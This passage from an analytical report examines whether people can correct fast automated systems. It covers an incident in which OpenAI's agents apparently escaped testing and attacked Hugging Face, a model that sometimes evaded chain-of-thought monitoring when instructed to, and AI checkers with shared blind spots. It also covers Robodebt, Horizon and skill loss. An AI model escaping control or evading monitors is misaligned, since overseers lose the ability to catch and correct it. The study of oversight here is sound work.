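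Faster detection alone would not have been enough, because people also had to understand the warnings and check that their fix had worked. OpenAI had a warning on 27 June and an obvious breakdown a week later. It repaired the fault it had found and restarted the tests, and the agents were on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped how much the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

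Hugging Face corrected its part of the problem much sooner. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. In its public statement, OpenAI (2026) credits both Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity, and says that Hugging Face was already using open-source models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact. This is some evidence for Davidson's hope that people will be able to use AI to correct AI.

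Tracing the attack took another week because Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, but OpenAI had the records of what its agents had been doing. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day of the disclosure, but didn't yet know that its own agents were involved. Willison reports that OpenAI learned this only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

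News of another incident took longer to reach the people responsible for the affected system. An AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The remedy is better monitoring if nobody noticed the access for most of that time, or a reporting deadline if somebody knew and did not say so, like the 24 hours that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission gives manufacturers.

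These two incidents show that people can be slow to correct a fast system for reasons that have little to do with human reaction time, as when companies wait to be sure there is a problem before they tell one another. The incidents can't show that correction is getting slower, because nobody knows how many similar ones people stopped within an hour or have yet to discover.

### Twice the code, the same share of reversals

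The best evidence that people can keep up comes from software development. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. Output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 changes per developer per month, and by the end AI had written about 90% of the changes.

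The company's developers made more reversals, but the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. If faster work had overwhelmed the company's checks, that share would probably have risen. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks.

Human review became less thorough over the same period. The number of changes per month tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

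| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The reversal rate may have stayed steady because the automated reviewers are doing the job well, or because developers are missing faults they used to find, since nobody reverses a change until somebody notices it is wrong. He and colleagues warn that reversals and quick repairs are short-term measures of quality that miss some defects, breakdowns and code that is hard to maintain. These measures are stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline. The company was also close to an ideal case, with many new projects and no limit on what developers could spend on AI.

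Human review has also declined outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and this share held steady. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, although the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", contributors whose work showed much stronger signs of automation, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was therefore already getting less review than others' before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes. These figures don't show whether the remaining reviewers understand what they approve.

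Software is also unusually easy to correct, because a company controls its own code, keeps every earlier version, and can often restore one in minutes. But the July attack crossed from one company to another, and neither could see all of it. The evidence so far suggests that faster decisions are most likely to outrun correction where errors cross organisational boundaries and nobody has the authority to halt everything at once.

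### Tracking correction times

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how correction times change as automation increases. An organisation could record when each serious error began, when someone noticed it, when they found the cause, and when the remedy took effect. These records would show which stage caused the delay. Knight noticed its error quickly but was slow to act, while Hugging Face stopped the attack within days but needed another week to learn where it came from.

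Correction keeps pace if the number of decisions made before a typical error is corrected stays level or falls. If that number keeps rising, correction is falling behind, even if people correct errors in fewer days than they used to. For example, the company that He and colleagues studied made 3.1 times as many changes per month as before. If a typical fault used to stay in its code for ten days, developers would now have to remove it in about three so that no more changes are built on top of it than before.

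A simple average of correction times would make recent years look better than they were. If people have already corrected an error that began last month, they must have corrected it quickly, while the slower ones are still undiscovered. It would be fairer for researchers to take all the known errors that began in a given month, calculate the share that people corrected within 30 days, and revise that figure as older errors came to light. Organisations could also plant harmless faults and count how many their staff found.

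Software companies could start with their existing logs, which show when each change went in and when somebody reversed it. Exchanges have similar records of halts and cancelled trades. For benefits offices, hospitals and AI agents that work across several companies, someone would first have to require records of these dates. A regulator could ask for the dates on the incident report form, along with the number of decisions the system made between them.

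## Does unreadable machine reasoning hide errors?

Hugging Face could not trace the July 2026 attack by itself because OpenAI had the records. Making the AI's reasoning readable would not have helped, since Hugging Face had no access to it. People call AI systems opaque for several reasons, and each interferes with correction differently.

### Four kinds of opacity

Sometimes a company could explain a decision but keeps the record secret. Before answering, many AI models now write out their reasoning step by step in a text called the chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways of governing AI systems while they run, reports that OpenAI shows customers only a summary of this text for some models, whereas Anthropic has a setting that returns all of it. Companies have reason to withhold the full text, since rivals could use it to train their own models and it sometimes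 contains dangerous information, as Davies and Bearman note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Secrecy mainly obstructs tracing, and a court can often end it by ordering the company to hand over the record.

In other cases the record is open, but the people who need it lack the expertise to read it. A claimant may receive the complete log of a benefits decision but be unable to follow it. Officials without that expertise also have more trouble deciding on a remedy, because if they can't judge between two explanations, they have to trust whoever is explaining. Reid and colleagues point out that mistakes in software tend to surface quickly and programs can test for them, but that checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. A shortage of experts would therefore delay correction more in a law firm than in a software company.

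Some models are hard to explain, even for the people who built them. Hadfield and Koh conclude that AI agents are optimizers, but that nobody can be sure what they are optimizing. This makes it harder to trace an error to its cause and, later, to confirm that a fix worked. If engineers retrain a model and an error stops appearing, they can't easily tell whether they have removed the cause or only suppressed the error in the cases they tested.

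Many agents may also each make part of a decision, so that no single record covers all of it. An error can then be hard to notice, because every firm may see its own agent behaving normally. Somebody has to combine the records to find the cause, and several owners may have to agree before anyone can act.

| Kind of opacity | Example | Steps it harms most | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A supplier withholds its agent's reasoning | Tracing | A legal duty to disclose |
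| Lack of expertise | A claimant can't follow the log she receives | Tracing and deciding | Independent experts |
| Models that resist explanation | Engineers can't say why a model refused a claim | Tracing and checking the remedy | Research, or tests that need no explanation |
| Decisions spread over many agents | Ten firms' agents each handle part of an order | Noticing, tracing and acting | Shared records |

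All four kinds make it harder to trace an error to its cause, but they do much less to stop people noticing an error with a visible result. In the ByHeart case, officials noticed the sick babies and got the formula recalled without finding the root cause. But because the cause was unknown, ByHeart had to withdraw its whole product, and a fault that nobody has found may return.

### How much of the reasoning people can read

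Models write a chain of thought mainly because it improves their answers, but people or other AI systems can also read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this as a promising but imperfect way to oversee AI, and warns that it may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* agrees that it may be fragile, but says it could be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which it found reassuring.

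OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published six months later on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules, and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. The number of flags is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that is harder to monitor might also receive fewer of them. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

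Other companies have noticed something similar. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible and informative. They also report that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI looked at why models differ in how much they can do without writing out their reasoning, and in how well they can control what they write. Models did more without written reasoning if their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some design changes had the same effect. Training by reward, or on text produced by other models, could give them more control over what they wrote. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability,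 but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

News reports said Astra used a new design that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. The problem resembles the game of ten firms, because each developer may want readable reasoning but hesitate to accept its drawbacks unless its rivals do too.

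Davies and Bearman list five conditions for the chain of thought to be useful in monitoring:

1. The model has to need written reasoning for complex tasks.
2. The text has to be in readable human language.
3. It has to reflect the computation that produced the answer.
4. The monitor has to catch harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor has to do better with the text than with the model's actions alone.

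They propose that developers publish a measure of each. None of the three leading developers they examined reports all five measures, but each measure has appeared in at least one developer's reports, so publishing all five seems feasible.

The third condition is the hardest to confirm. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, and the test was strict. Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test. An investigator should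 therefore treat a chain of thought as useful evidence that still needs checking, much like a clerk's account of why she refused a claim.

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal activity directly. One tool, the activation probe, is a small program that learns to recognise a particular pattern in that activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI now uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring. Other models then examine the reasoning and actions, and AI investigators can review a full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in.

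A probe can show investigators where to look, but it detects only the patterns it was trained on, and it can't trace, step by step, how a claimant's file led to a refusal. *Beyond Training* still classed monitoring of internal activity as research-stage in September 2026.

### Cheap work and expensive checks

Firms may use AI even when they can't check its work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why with a model that compares two costs. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work.) The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a firm automates the task once this cost drops below a worker's wage. The cost of having a person check the result is

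*cost of checking = wage × time until the result shows ÷ experience*

A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a new company was a good investment. Until then, somebody is responsible for any error that nobody can see yet. Experienced people can often judge a result before it is known, which makes checking cheaper, but they also earn more. If their wages rise faster than their efficiency, checking becomes more expensive overall. A firm leaves work unchecked when checking costs more than the firm is willing to pay.

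Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, and that harder tasks are proportionally more expensive both to automate and to check. AI can do the easiest 50 for less than a worker's wage, and firms can afford to check the easiest 40, so AI does 10 tasks unchecked. If computing power then doubles, AI can do all 100 tasks, but firms can still check only 40, which leaves 60 unchecked. If the checkers also lose a fifth of their experience, firms can check only 32, which leaves 68 unchecked.

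Catalini and colleagues expect experience to decline because AI takes over the routine work that juniors learn from. They cite a 2025 study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fall is evidence that fewer people are learning these jobs, but it doesn't yet show that anyone has become worse at checking. They also point out that experts' corrections to an AI system's work become training data that helps automate the experts' own jobs.

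Leaving work unchecked can make sense for a firm even when it is bad for everyone else. Suppose a check costs £10 and prevents an average of £30 of harm, but the firm would pay for only a fifth of that harm. The check would save the firm only £6, so a firm that cares only about profit would skip it. If the law made the firm pay for more than a third of the harm, the check would be worth its cost to the firm. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend stricter liability, along with better monitoring tools and simulated practice for people who no longer learn on the job.

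They present a theory and do not measure the gap in any real industry. They also count AI labour as productive only if people can afford to verify it. That exaggerates the danger, because a system that is right 98% of the time does plenty of useful work even if nobody checks it. Their argument about incentives is more convincing, because it assumes only that checking is expensive and that other people bear much of the harm.

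### A checker with blind spots

A firm that can't afford human checkers may use AI to check AI. As computing gets cheaper, the firm may be able to check every decision this way. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence, because a checker may share the errors of the system it checks, especially if both are built on the same model.

Suppose a system makes errors in 2% of cases and an independent checker catches 95% of them. Only 0.1% of all decisions are then errors that slip through. Now suppose the checker is blind to 40% of the errors, because it makes the same mistakes itself, and catches 95% of the rest. The errors it cannot see make up 0.8% of all decisions, and it misses another 0.06%. In total 0.86% slip through, more than eight times as many as before. The general formula is

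*errors that slip through = error rate × (blind share + (1 − blind share) × miss rate)*

where the miss rate is the share of visible errors that the checker overlooks. For an office that makes 20,000 decisions a day, the results are:

| Checking | Errors that slip through | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 400 |
| One independent checker | 0.1% | 20 |
| One checker blind to 40% of errors | 0.86% | 172 |
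| The same checker, improved to catch 99% of the errors it can see | 0.81% | 162 |
| Two copies of the original blind checker | 0.80% | 161 |
| Two such checkers with unrelated blind spots | 0.37% | 74 |

Improving the checker or adding a second copy of it barely helps, because neither addresses the blind spot. Adding a checker with different weaknesses cuts the remaining errors by more than half. The office might also never notice the problem, because if it tests the checker only on the kinds of error the checker can recognise, it will measure a catch rate of 95% when the true rate is 57%.

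The 40% figure is invented, and good measurements of shared blind spots are scarce. Exame reports a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6.2 Astra examined records of rule violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The newer model failed to flag 19% of the records when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, but the comparison doesn't show that they do, because the same checker did much better without the reasoning. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified, which could also have misled an unrelated checker. OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't explain the result or give the number of records.

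Other experiments have found that reading an AI's reasoning helps a monitor catch problems it would miss if it saw only the AI's actions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a study in which this benefit depended heavily on how capable the monitor was and whether it could see the original question. The paper argues that researchers should measure the limits of this monitoring under realistic conditions before regulators rely on it.

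### Why errors may come to light anyway

A sceptic can answer that institutions have never been able to read their workers' minds. A manager who rejects an application may not know her real reason, and a committee may have no single reason at all. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI agent's goals to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. Employers have managed with incomplete contracts for centuries by watching results, auditing accounts and dismissing people who do badly.

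Readable software has not guaranteed quick correction either. Engineers could have read every line of Knight Capital's faulty program, but staff were slow to stop it. Horizon, the software at the centre of Britain's Post Office case, was an ordinary accounting system. In both cases, people failed to use information they could have understood.

Software is also easier to investigate than people in some ways, because it can keep a complete log and run the same case again. If a benefits system has refused a claim, an investigator can change one fact in the file, such as the claimant's address, and see whether the decision changes. By repeating this with a thousand files, she can find out which facts affect the decisions without understanding how the model works internally. The same test wouldn't work on a clerk, who would remember the first file and might guess what she was testing.

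According to Business Today, OpenAI similarly replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI built the system after learning what had gone wrong. But in September, when a model in training reached the live internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

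Logs and reruns have limits too. An office can repeat a decision only if it has kept the same version of the model and all the information the model received. An agent that negotiated with a supplier last month can't repeat the negotiation if the supplier has since changed its prices. And if several companies' agents made the decision together, an investigator needs every company's logs.

The sceptic's best argument is that many errors show up in results, so people can find them without reading the reasoning. Catalini and colleagues agree that people can safely use an AI system they don't understand if they can verify what it produces, and they give mathematical proofs and predictions of protein shapes as examples. Unreadable reasoning hides very little in tasks like these. Someone can check a proof line by line, for instance, without knowing how the machine found it.

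### Harms that results do not show in time

Checking results works badly when harm is slow to appear. Catalini and colleagues mention thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. If each of the benefits software's 100 daily errors took five years to cause visible harm, the office would make more than 180,000 wrong decisions before it saw any sign of trouble. Reading the software's reasoning might reveal the fault on the first day.

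Harm can also go unnoticed because it is spread thinly. Suppose a thousand offices each decide 500 claims a month, and an update to their shared software raises the error rate from 2% to 2.2%. Each office then makes an average of 11 errors a month instead of 10, which no manager would notice, but together the offices make 1,000 more errors a month. Combining their figures would show the change only if the offices recorded errors in the same way. The firms also have the least incentive to prevent this kind of harm, because people who each lose a little rarely sue.

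Other harms go unmeasured because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it. A company may also measure the wrong thing. For example, if an agent improves the quarterly figures by neglecting maintenance, the figures look good until something breaks.

Whether a decision was wrong sometimes depends on the reason for it. An employer may lawfully reject an applicant for lack of experience but not for her religion, though she is rejected either way. Rerunning the application with a different religion would catch a simple case of discrimination, but an investigator has to suspect religious discrimination before testing for it. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

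Unreadable reasoning therefore matters most when harms are slow, diffuse and unmeasured. It is also hardest to find out whether reading the reasoning helps in these cases, because nobody yet knows which decisions were wrong.

### Trials with planted faults

Researchers could get around this by planting the faults themselves. They could take a test copy of a benefits system, introduce 60 faults and ask teams of investigators to find the causes. Half of the faults would do visible harm at once, and the other half would cause harm that appeared in the simulated records only after several years. The researchers would assign teams at random to different kinds of evidence:

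| Team | What it receives |
|---|---|
| A | Results only |
| B | Results, logs and the ability to rerun cases |
| C | The same as B, plus the chain of thought |
| D | The same as C, plus probes of internal activity |

They would record how many causes each team found, how long it took and whether its repair stopped the error from returning. They should also count the wrong causes that teams named confidently, since AISI's result suggests that extra text can mislead. Another group could investigate an office run by clerks, with similar faults planted in their written instructions. This comparison is needed to tell whether the AI system was harder to correct than the people it replaced.

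If the sceptics are right, team B should trace nearly as many faults as teams C and D, and do no worse than the people investigating the clerks. If unreadable reasoning hides errors, team B should fall behind on the slow faults. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the chain of thought was becoming less useful, as OpenAI's researchers expect. Developers could begin with Davies and Bearman's fifth measure, which already compares monitors with and without the chain of thought.

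Offices that already use AI checkers could run a cheaper trial. Each month, experienced people would re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen decisions that the checker had approved, without seeing its assessment. In the worked example, they would find about one error if the checker was independent and about nine if it could not detect 40% of errors. The sample would have to include old cases whose results had become known, because the reviewers might miss some of the same errors as the checker.

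Outsiders would need more access to the leading models than they usually get. Davies and Bearman recommend that their comparison of developers be repeated with deeper access, either by evaluators working inside the companies or by an independent verification organisation. OpenAI has since agreed to admit some form of embedded evaluators, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. The terms of access will matter. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full chain of thought, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Under that restriction, an evaluator can't find out whether another company's model would have caught more.

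## Do automated systems become too costly to replace?

People can prove that a system is faulty and still keep it, even when they know of a better one, because switching would cost too much. This problem, called lock-in, could prevent course correction even if AI made errors easy to notice and trace.

### Four routes to lock-in

A system can become hard to leave simply because many others use it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because suppliers improve them and more workers learn to use them. Suppose offices choose one at a time between systems A and B. Half the offices prefer A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10 points, but each earlier adopter of a system adds 1 point to its value. An office that prefers A will still choose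 B if

*adopters of B − adopters of A > preference for A ÷ gain per adopter*

which here means a lead of more than 10 offices. After that every office chooses B, and the lead can only grow. If the offices arrive in random order, one system gets this far ahead after an average of 121 choices. Luck decides which one, and Arthur showed that it can be the one with less long-run potential.

Economists dispute how often this happens. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence for the best-known example, the claim that the QWERTY keyboard beat a better layout. They also pointed out that the owner of a much better product can profit by helping customers switch.

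Lock-in can also come from losing the people who knew how to do the work. This loss may begin before the automated system arrives. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, but each new human expert takes years to train.

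Other systems may come to depend on the automated one. A benefits office might install software to calculate payments, and a few years later the tax office, the housing department and the fraud investigators may all be using its data. Replacing the software then means changing their systems too.

Finally, some people profit from the system or would take the blame for its faults. Suppliers want to keep their contracts, and managers may have promised savings. These people can block a replacement that would be cheap for everyone else, particularly if they also decide whether to admit that the system is faulty.

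### A price that rises while people wait

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive.

Suppose a faulty system causes 10 million in harm a year, and the people in charge look five years ahead. Removing the fault is worth up to 50 million to them. Replacing the system would cost 20 million at first, and that cost would rise by 8 million with each year the system is in use.

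| Years in use | Cost of replacement | Value of removing the fault | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 50 million | Replace |
| 2 | 36 million | 50 million | Replace |
| 3.75 | 50 million | 50 million | Either |
| 5 | 60 million | 50 million | Keep |
| 10 | 100 million | 50 million | Keep |

After 3.75 years they keep the system, although they know about the fault. The general formula is

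*years until lock-in = (yearly harm × years considered − initial replacement cost) ÷ yearly rise in replacement cost*

Keeping the system may still be a mistake. After five years, a replacement would cost 60 million and pay for itself in six years. If the owners will eventually replace the system, each year of delay costs them 18 million, which is 10 million in harm plus 8 million added to the price of the replacement. This is lock-in but not yet a point of no return, because the owners could still afford to replace it.

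The timing of lock-in depends heavily on whose losses the decision-makers count. If half the harm falls on people they ignore, removing the system is worth only 25 million to them, and lock-in comes after about seven and a half months. If they count all the harm and look ten years ahead, lock-in comes after ten years.

The figures are invented, and replacement costs may not rise steadily. The example also assumes that the decision-makers admit the fault as soon as they learn of it. Two government inquiries show what can happen when they don't.

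### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The software compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the income people declared while claiming benefits. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and could bill her for benefits she had properly received while she had no income. The law based benefits on what people actually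 earned in each fortnight.

Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. After the full launch in September 2016, the Department of Human Services sent out 20,000 notices a week. It left its compliance division's telephone number off the notices so that people would have to reply online. By late January 2017, 76% of the people subject to the online system had debts based on averaging.

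Officials had known about the legal problem since before the scheme began.

| Date | Who warned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services | The proposal to cabinet left out averaging and wrongly claimed that the way of assessing income would not change |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Recipients, journalists and welfare groups | Ministers defended the scheme and went on the attack in the media |
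| From March 2017 | Terry Carney and other tribunal members | The Department of Human Services corrected individual cases but continued averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors | The department tried to end the court case by recalculating the debt as nil, but also sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |

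Staff who dealt with the public also warned their superiors. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Shorten praised Colleen Taylor, a front-line worker who had taken her concerns to the head of the department.

The tribunal should have been an effective check, because its members understood the error. Carney gave the first of five rulings against the scheme on 8 March 2017, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. But nobody published rulings at that level. An appeal would have made them public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains, and the department did not appeal. People who won had their own debts corrected, but the software kept making the same error in other cases.

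The ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials gave him a false account of how they had handled the earlier legal advice. He reported in April that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers then used his report against their critics. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes Holmes expressing dismay that the ombudsman and three other official bodies had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

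Two people forced a change by taking the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and on 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. The announcement came more than three years after the full launch and about five years after the first legal warning.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and with the debts it cancelled, the total came to about A$1.75 billion. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being caught up in the scheme, and knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from one of the scheme's letters. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

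Robodebt was easy to switch off, and the government stopped the averaging about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice. But it had announced a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion, mostly through this scheme, and ministers had publicly defended the scheme. The prime minister cited the commission's estimate that Robodebt saved only A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind back.

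### Horizon

The British Post Office has found it much harder to remove Horizon, the software its branches use for their accounts. It began installing Horizon in about September 1999 and had it in every branch by early 2002. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that faults in the software could make the accounts show losses that had never occurred.

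Postmasters, who run branches under contract, began to complain almost immediately, and Members of Parliament later took up their cause. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) dates the first press reports to 2009, the year postmasters formed a campaign group. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version could make such errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained, for practical purposes, that the system's data was always accurate.

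The warnings failed partly because the Post Office treated the software's output as proof. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the postmaster, and between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted postmasters in England and Wales. If a postmaster disputed the loss, the evidence against her was the same figures she believed were wrong. Courts across the UK wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu's replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system*. Some went to prison or became bankrupt, and families have linked several suicides to the scandal. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

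About 555 claimants sued the Post Office together, and in 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk that these had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Parliament did not pass a law to clear people's names until 2024, after a television drama that January brought the scandal to national attention. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice has quashed 611 convictions under that law and that claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026.

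The Post Office still uses Horizon. Fujitsu supplied new versions in 2010 and 2017, and in 2019 the judge considered the current one far more robust than its predecessors. Williams has since heard evidence that this view may no longer be wholly justified. The Post Office tried to build its own replacement but dropped the project over its cost, according to The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software*. It then agreed to pay Fujitsu £47 million for another year, until March 2027. The government blames past under-investment, according to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*.

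The consultancy Accenture won a £322.8 million contract to take over Horizon, and OneView Commerce won a £169.2 million contract to help replace it. By June 2026, the Post Office had postponed signing the replacement contract three times. OneView Commerce (2026) announced the contract that August, so branches will still be using Horizon more than seven years after the court's ruling.

Neither Robodebt nor the software behind the Horizon scandal was modern AI. Both cases also fit Collingridge's dilemma poorly, because somebody knew about the danger before each launch, when the systems were still easy to change. The people harmed, their lawyers, journalists and judges corrected both systems from outside. This supports the optimists' claim that people don't need to control a system from inside to correct it. But the outsiders needed years, and they could rely on payslips and bank records that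 the software had not produced. These are also two of the worst known cases, so they can't show how often institutions correct faulty software promptly.

### Skills that fade

The Post Office could in principle hire another supplier. An organisation that wanted to return the work to people would also need people who could do it.

The best-known evidence that AI can erode skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth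 that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648.

The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the study provides no evidence about trainees. The clinics also did far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 in all, and busier doctors may have been less thorough.

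In the study's second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, also below the original 28.4%. If the software helps doctors, something else, such as the workload or a change in the patients, may have reduced detection both with and without AI. A convincing replication would have hospitals adopt the software at randomly chosen times, and compare unassisted examinations at hospitals that had it with those at hospitals still waiting for it.

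Pilots have worked with automation for longer. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' manual control skills were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If this applies to office work, a clerk might remember how to fill in the forms but be slower to notice that a claim makes no sense.

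People who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish secondary-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. These students solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without it, but scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers largely avoided the loss. This is better evidence than the colonoscopy study because the researchers assigned classes at random, although it covered only a few school lessons rather than a career. The study supports Catalini and colleagues' worry about where future experts will come from, but also suggests that the software's design matters.

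### Why AI may be easier to replace

A sceptic could argue that AI is less likely to cause lock-in than older software. Firms change AI models often because developers keep releasing better ones and because switching sometimes requires only changing a setting and repeating tests. Instructions in ordinary language are also easier to move to another supplier than code written for one machine.

AI also makes it cheaper to rewrite old software, as in the July 2026 port of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs. In the replacement example, halving both the initial cost and the yearly increase would delay lock-in from 3.75 years to ten. If AI made rewriting cheaper still, organisations might be able to replace systems they have been stuck with for decades.

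Bun was a favourable case, however, because its code is public and it has many automated tests for checking whether a new version behaves like the old one. A new version of Horizon that passed such tests might show the same false losses. Much of the cost of replacing an accounting system also comes from moving records, training staff and keeping thousands of branches open during the change, rather than from writing code.

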